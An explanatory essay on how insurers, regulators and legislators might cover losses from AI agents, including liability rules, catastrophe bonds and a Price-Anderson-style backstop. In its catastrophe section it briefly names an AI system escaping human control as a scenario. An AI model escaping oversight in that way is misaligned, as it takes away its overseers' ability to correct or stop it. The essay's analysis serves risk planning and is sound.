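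Courts often decide such cases using the Hand formula, which compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a $20,000 filter would have cut the chance of a $1 million loss from 5% to 2%. Its expected benefit is 3% of $1 million, or $30,000, so a court could find the company negligent for not using it. The certificate wouldn't change that calculation, though the audit records might help the company defend its other choices.

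Legislators could give certificates more weight. Ohio and Utah already offer a legal defence to companies that follow recognised cybersecurity standards. Under some proposals for AI, governments would license private auditors, and if a product passed their tests, courts would presume that its maker had been careful enough. But a weak or outdated standard could then protect careless companies from lawsuits.

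### What competition law allows

Trout and colleagues say US competition law doesn't prevent insurers from pooling claims data, because the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 largely leaves insurance regulation to the states. They therefore regard insurers' refusal to share data as a choice. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission also issued a policy statement on how companies could share cybersecurity information.

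Competition law is more of an obstacle to agreeing on policy wording and minimum requirements than to sharing data. Five insurers could send their claims data to an independent body that publishes average losses. Agreeing not to insure any agent without a particular certificate would be much riskier, because a developer who couldn't get the certificate would have no other insurer to turn to.

Trout and colleagues recommend that reinsurers, industry associations and regulators lead coordination, so that competing insurers don't have to make agreements with one another. Reinsurers have considerable influence because cyber insurers pass them about half of their premiums. A reinsurer could refuse to cover an insurer that doesn't record which customers use AI agents. But reinsurers compete too, and the insurer could turn to one with easier terms.

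Industry associations can publish model wording that insurers are free to use or ignore. The Insurance Services Office has already done this for AI exclusions. The industry has so far coordinated faster on removing AI cover than on providing it, but the same process could produce standard wording for policies that cover AI agents.

### Duties to report AI incidents

Trout and colleagues doubt that voluntary sharing will be enough, because companies won't readily disclose near misses that could damage their reputations. Insurers may even make the problem worse. There is evidence that some cyber insurers have helped customers keep damaging findings out of court. After a breach, an insurer often sends a lawyer first, who hires the technical investigators. If the lawyer can keep the investigators' report confidential, other companies can't learn from it.

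Governments already require companies to report some cyber incidents. California passed the first US state law requiring companies to tell people when a breach exposes their data, and other states followed. In 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted cyber disclosure rules for public companies. Trout and colleagues want similar rules for severe AI incidents, along with a voluntary, anonymous database at NIST for less serious ones.

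The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but much of that information will go only to regulators, so insurers may not be able to use it. In the US, a government plan from July 2025 recommended a centre for sharing information about AI threats to critical infrastructure. When the AIUC report came out a year later, the effort appeared to have stalled. Even if it succeeded, the centre would cover few of the businesses that use agents.

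A reporting duty would also miss incidents that nobody notices. An agent can keep running normally while producing plausible but wrong answers. If a bookkeeping agent puts a few expenses in the wrong category each week, its owner may not find out until a tax inspection years later. Trout and colleagues therefore want standards to require software that monitors agents for unusual behaviour.

The reports would also need a common format. If three insurers record the same kind of failure as a software error, professional negligence and an AI mistake, a shared database will seem to contain three different problems. The proposed format would include the kind of agent and model, the harm, the estimated cost, the cause and any technical logs. Reviewers of the AIUC report warned that a form detailed enough to be useful could be a heavy burden for companies that only use agents. As a compromise, they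 suggested recording general kinds of agent failure and leaving industry-specific details to existing reporting systems.

### What regulators can require

Regulators can also collect data without waiting for insurers to cooperate. US state regulators, through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, already make insurers report their cyber business separately. Trout and colleagues take their loss ratios from those reports and want a similar report for AI, covering premiums, loss ratios and the number of policies.

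Pressure from regulators and Lloyd's has worked at least partly against silent cyber cover. Currat and colleagues report that it made up only about 7% of losses in the UK regulator's 2022 stress test, far less than in the 2019 test. But half of insurance groups in Bermuda, a major insurance centre, still had some. Bermuda's regulator has begun to emphasise that insurers should check how their policies treat losses from AI, including mistakes in automated decisions. Insurers there must include any significant exposure in the risk assessments they submit.

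In April 2026, British financial authorities worked with the country's cybersecurity agency to look for weaknesses that Anthropic's Mythos model might expose in important computer systems. That work concerned attacks on financial firms and didn't require insurers to report how much they might lose because of their customers' AI agents.

A separate AI report for US regulators would show how quickly the new AI policies are selling and whether they make money. But it would leave out silent coverage, which accounts for most of insurers' exposure to agents. To measure that, regulators would have to ask insurers to record whether an agent contributed to each cyber, liability or professional indemnity claim.

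## Who would pay for an AI catastrophe

Better data and common standards would help insurers cover agents' everyday mistakes, but they wouldn't give insurers the money to pay for the worst disasters. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could absorb catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain. Above about $50 billion, they expect private insurers to provide only a small first layer of cover. Their examples include terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon, critical infrastructure collapsing, and an AI system escaping human control with no clear way to regain it.

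An AI-enabled pandemic could easily exceed the $50 billion threshold. Trout and colleagues estimate that Covid-19 caused over $10 trillion in direct health losses in the US, in 2026 dollars, so a pandemic a hundredth as costly would still cost over $100 billion.

Under policies they have already sold, insurers could owe money for a larger disaster than they would knowingly cover. Lloyd's *Business Blackout* (2015), written with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, describes a hypothetical attack in which hackers damage 50 generators and cut off power to 93 million Americans. In the mildest version, direct losses come to $61 billion and insurers pay $21 billion, mostly under ordinary property and liability policies. Insurers that haven't excluded AI losses could similarly owe part of the cost of an AI disaster.

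### From $100 billion of damage to trillions

Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the US several trillion dollars of GDP over five years. This figure doesn't come from a model of an AI disaster, though PYMNTS calls it an estimate. Trout and colleagues point to two older cyber scenarios, one of which is the blackout. In both, the loss is the total gap over five years between forecast GDP and GDP after the disaster. A total gap of $3 trillion would average about 2% of US GDP a year.

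In the other scenario, from *Sybil Logic Bomb Cyber Catastrophe Scenario* (Ruffle, Bowman and colleagues, 2014), a malicious insider plants code in a routine update to database software that has half the world market. The code slowly corrupts companies' data and backups for 15 months before anyone finds the cause, or for two years in the worst version. People then lose trust in computer systems generally. Ruffle and colleagues describe the scenario as a stress test, not a prediction.

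Lloyd's and the Cambridge researchers later modelled an attack on payment systems and estimated that it would cost the world $3.5 trillion over five years (Claims Journal, 2023). The Record's *Lloyd’s of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* gives the probability of that scenario.

| Scenario | GDP lost over five years | Chance in any year |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted database software | $4.5 trillion to $15 trillion worldwide | About 1 in 100 |
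| Attack on the US power grid | $243 billion to $1.02 trillion in the US | Within insurers' 1-in-200 benchmark |
| Attack on payment systems | $3.5 trillion worldwide, including $1.1 trillion in the US | About 1 in 30 |

Ruffle and colleagues say their 1 in 100 estimate came from expert judgement and was "not rigorously determined". Trout and colleagues give no probability for the AI disaster.

In the blackout scenario, GDP losses are 4.0 to 4.6 times the direct losses. At that ratio, $100 billion of damage would lead to GDP losses of about $400 billion to $460 billion, not several trillion dollars. A $3 trillion loss would require a multiple of 30. Even the worst version of the scenario, with $223 billion of direct losses, costs the US only about $1 trillion, and the economy recovers before the end of the third year.

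The database scenario comes closer. If the US bore the same share of the loss as in the payments scenario, about 31%, it would lose between $1.4 trillion and $4.7 trillion. The scenario also resembles a plausible AI failure, because a faulty model could keep running while giving slightly wrong answers. But the loss is so large partly because nobody finds the fault for at least 15 months. A single fault in AI software is less likely to last that long, because developers replace the software so often.

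Trout and colleagues also describe how insurers could make the slump worse:

1. After the disaster, insurers find that they owe money for AI losses they never priced, and they exclude AI or charge far more for it.
2. Businesses refuse to approve agents that have no cover, so they stop adopting them or remove the ones they have.
3. Investors lose confidence in AI companies, and regulators impose new restrictions.
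4. Spending on AI, which has been a main source of US growth, falls sharply.

Suppose a hospital group requires every supplier of an AI agent to carry $10 million of liability cover. If one supplier's insurer adds an exclusion, the hospitals have to waive the requirement or stop using the agent, even if it has never made a mistake.

Neither cyber scenario includes this withdrawal of insurance. Ruffle and colleagues assumed falls in productivity, share prices and consumption, and the blackout researchers assumed falls in consumption, labour productivity, exports and confidence. The scenarios therefore provide no evidence of how much insurers would add to the damage by withdrawing cover.

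The last two steps could happen without insurers. Trout and colleagues cite a projection that technology companies will spend about $400 billion a year on AI infrastructure. If investors halved that for five years, spending would fall by $1 trillion, though US GDP would fall by less because part of the money buys imports. Trout and colleagues accept that disappointing profits alone could cause such a collapse. A fall in investment is a more convincing cause of a trillion-dollar loss than a shortage of insurance.

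### What happened after 11 September 2001

The evidence that insurers can deepen a slump comes mainly from the attacks of 11 September 2001. Trout and colleagues estimate that the attacks cost about $150 billion in total in 2026 dollars, including $14 billion for loss of life and $42 billion for property. The remaining $94 billion was mostly lost economic activity. The total was about 2.7 times the $56 billion of direct losses, a smaller multiple than in the blackout scenario.

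After the September 11 attacks, insurers excluded terrorism from commercial policies. Construction projects stopped because lenders required terrorism cover, according to Insurance Journal's *Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Introduced in Senate Committee* (2026). Airlines also struggled to get the cover they needed to fly. Late in 2002, Congress created a federal backstop, a promise that the government will pay part of the losses if they become large enough. Insurers then returned to the market.

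Research that Trout and colleagues cite attributes most of the total loss to fear, which changed consumers' behavior. If insurers' retreat caused a quarter of the $94 billion, it cost about $24 billion, or 16% of the total. It might have cost much more if the government hadn't intervened.

Most insurers now cover AI agents in policies they haven't priced for that risk, as insurers did with terrorism before 2001. One very large loss from AI agents would give them all the same reason to add exclusions at once.

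It is less convincing about what would happen next. In 2001, lenders already required insurance that included terrorism, whereas many businesses now use agents without explicit cover and might continue to. Insurers are also already excluding AI losses, so they would have less cover to withdraw suddenly later. Trout and colleagues themselves advise insurers to start excluding AI catastrophes now, so that everyone can see the gap in cover before a disaster.

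In other ways an AI disaster could be worse. A government can get builders working again by promising to cover losses from the next attack, but a similar promise wouldn't make people trust an AI model that had just caused a disaster. The US economy also depends far more on continued investment in AI than it did on any one construction project in 2001.

### A mutual owned by AI developers

Trout and colleagues suggest several sources of money for losses beyond ordinary insurance. One is a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its customers. Companies that build the most advanced AI models would pay premiums into it, and it would pay out if one of them caused a catastrophe.

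Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which US nuclear power companies own, has been proposed as a model for a mutual insurer owned by AI developers. It insures its members mainly against damage to their own plants and the cost of long shutdowns. A careless member can cost all the others money, so they have a reason to inspect one another and insist on safe practices. An AI mutual could also pay for safety research that no developer would fund alone.

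The main objection is that an AI mutual would have few members and might not collect enough money in time. If five developers each paid $400 million a year, the mutual would have $10 billion after five years without a claim, a third of what it would need for a $30 billion loss. It could demand the other $20 billion from its members after the disaster, but they might struggle to raise it because investors might be abandoning all AI companies by then.

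The mutual's members would also be close competitors. A developer might not want a rival's engineers to inspect its unreleased models, so the mutual would need independent staff. Trout and colleagues recommend involving conventional insurers for their expertise, but don't expect them to supply most of the money.

### Catastrophe bonds

Investors in a catastrophe bond put money in a trust before any disaster happens and receive a high rate of interest. If a disaster specified in the bond happens, the insurer takes some or all of the money to pay claims. Otherwise, the investors get their money back when the bond ends.

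Suppose an insurer raises $1 billion this way and pays investors 8% a year, or $80 million, on top of what they could earn on a safe investment. If the disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, the expected payout is $20 million a year, so the insurer pays four times the expected loss. In return, it knows the money will be there if the disaster happens. At the same rate, raising $30 billion would cost $2.4 billion a year.

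Catastrophe bonds remain a very small part of other insurance markets, providing about 0.5% of cyber cover, for example. For AI, the main difficulty is that developers know far more about their models than investors do, and investors who can't judge a risk either stay away or demand more interest. Some researchers hope that bond prices would reveal how likely a catastrophe is. But Trout and colleagues point out that someone would first have to assess the risk thoroughly, which requires the same standards, tests and audits as ordinary insurance.

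The bond would also need a clear trigger. Investors can check a hurricane's wind speed, but they might spend years disputing whether an AI model or an engineer caused a blackout.

### Special liability rules

A court can order a developer to pay only what it has. If a developer owes $30 billion and can raise $12 billion, its victims lose the other $18 billion. Legal scholars have proposed several changes to the ordinary rules:

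- Under strict liability, a developer would pay for certain catastrophic harms even if nobody proved it careless. Insurers could then concentrate on how likely the harm is and not on how a court would judge the developer's conduct.
- Under exclusive liability, victims could sue only one designated company, such as the developer. Insurers would know in advance whose policy would pay.
- Under shared residual liability, other AI companies would pay what the responsible one couldn't, which in this example is $18 billion.

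Each rule could weaken someone's reason to be careful. If victims can sue only the developer, a power company that recklessly gives an agent control of its grid may avoid paying for the damage, although the developer could usually still sue the power company. Shared liability makes careful developers pay for harm caused by a careless rival, but it also gives them a reason to police that rival.

Scholars disagree most about punitive damages. Limiting them would make liability easier to insure, because the awards are large and hard to predict. But Gabriel Weil, a co-author of the AIUC report, wants to expand them so that developers pay for near misses.

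Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $500 billion disaster, and the developer could pay at most $50 billion. The expected harm is $500 million, but the developer's expected bill is only $50 million. If the release also has a 10% chance of causing a much smaller accident, punitive damages of $4.5 billion for that accident, which the developer could still afford, would make up the $450 million difference. However, courts would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, and an insurer would have to predict their estimates.

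### How Price-Anderson would divide a $30 billion loss

The Price-Anderson Act divides the cost of a US nuclear accident among three groups. Conventional insurers pay about the first $500 million. The owners of every US reactor pay about the next $13 billion, which is collected after the accident and comes to about $137 million for each of roughly 95 reactors. The government is responsible for costs beyond that, but Congress hasn't set aside a fund for them. The law commits Congress to deciding how to compensate the remaining victims.

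| Size of loss | Insurers | Nuclear industry | Left to government |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $0.5 billion | $4.5 billion | None |
| $30 billion | $0.5 billion | $13 billion | $16.5 billion |
| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | $13 billion | $86.5 billion |

The government would therefore pay 55% of a $30 billion loss. Trout and colleagues credit the scheme with giving insurers the confidence to cover nuclear power, and note that it has so far earned the government a modest amount.

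Copying these amounts for AI would make taxpayers bear more of the loss than they need to. The $13 billion tier is about 3% of the projected $400 billion a year of spending on AI infrastructure. If developers agreed to cover $40 billion, a tenth of one year's spending, a $30 billion loss would cost insurers $0.5 billion, developers $29.5 billion and government nothing. But there are far fewer leading AI developers than reactors, so the failure of one company would remove a much larger share of the industry's tier. Developers would therefore need to pay some of the money in advance.

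### Whether a backstop subsidises risk-taking

The main argument against a backstop is that it creates moral hazard, as ordinary insurance can. Suppose a $50 million-a-year safety programme would cut the annual chance of a $30 billion accident from 1% to 0.7%. It would prevent $90 million of expected losses a year, more than it costs. But under the Price-Anderson amounts, insurers and the industry would together pay only $13.5 billion of the losses from an accident, so the programme would save them $40.5 million a year, less than it costs. A single developer would save even less, because it would pay only its own share of the industry's tier.

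Trout and colleagues call the US terrorism insurance backstop a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made companies less careful about the risk of terrorism.

Supporters of an explicit government backstop argue that an unofficial one already exists. After a catastrophe, the government would probably rescue important industries and help victims, whatever it had said beforehand, and companies know this. An explicit backstop would at least let the government demand something in return, such as stronger security, more disclosure and a regular fee. The government could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of AI models, which no private company could produce.

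In the example, a fee that matched the risk would make the safety programme worth its cost to the industry. The government's expected cost on its $16.5 billion share is $165 million a year at a 1% chance of an accident, and $115.5 million at 0.7%. If the government charged those amounts, the programme would save the industry another $49.5 million a year. The total saving would be $90 million, well above the programme's $50 million cost.

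This reply is convincing only if the government charges the fee and sets it at roughly the right level. Officials would have to distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.7% chance of a disaster that has never happened, and developers would lobby for the lower number. Security requirements may be more practical, because an inspector can check whether a developer meets them without knowing the exact probability of a disaster.

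### Proposals in 2026

Others besides AIUC support a government backstop for AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that Congress "prepare—but stage" a layered scheme like Price-Anderson for AI losses that the private market can't absorb. CSIS also recommends a federal database of AI incidents, and says its other recommendations depend on it because insurers lack the data to set prices. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, a law review article, also proposes a framework like Price-Anderson, partly to make sure victims are compensated.

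Congress has moved further on preventing AI catastrophes than on paying for them. In June 2026, two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, as Grande (2026) reports in *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The bill would also stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Disclosure could help insurers judge which developers are riskier, but it wouldn't provide money for victims.

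The terrorism backstop expires on 31 December 2027, but a Senate bill introduced in April would extend it for seven years. The backstop pays only for attacks that the US Treasury certifies as terrorism. It might cover some of the damage if terrorists used AI agents to attack a power grid, but not if a company's own agent shut down the grid by mistake.
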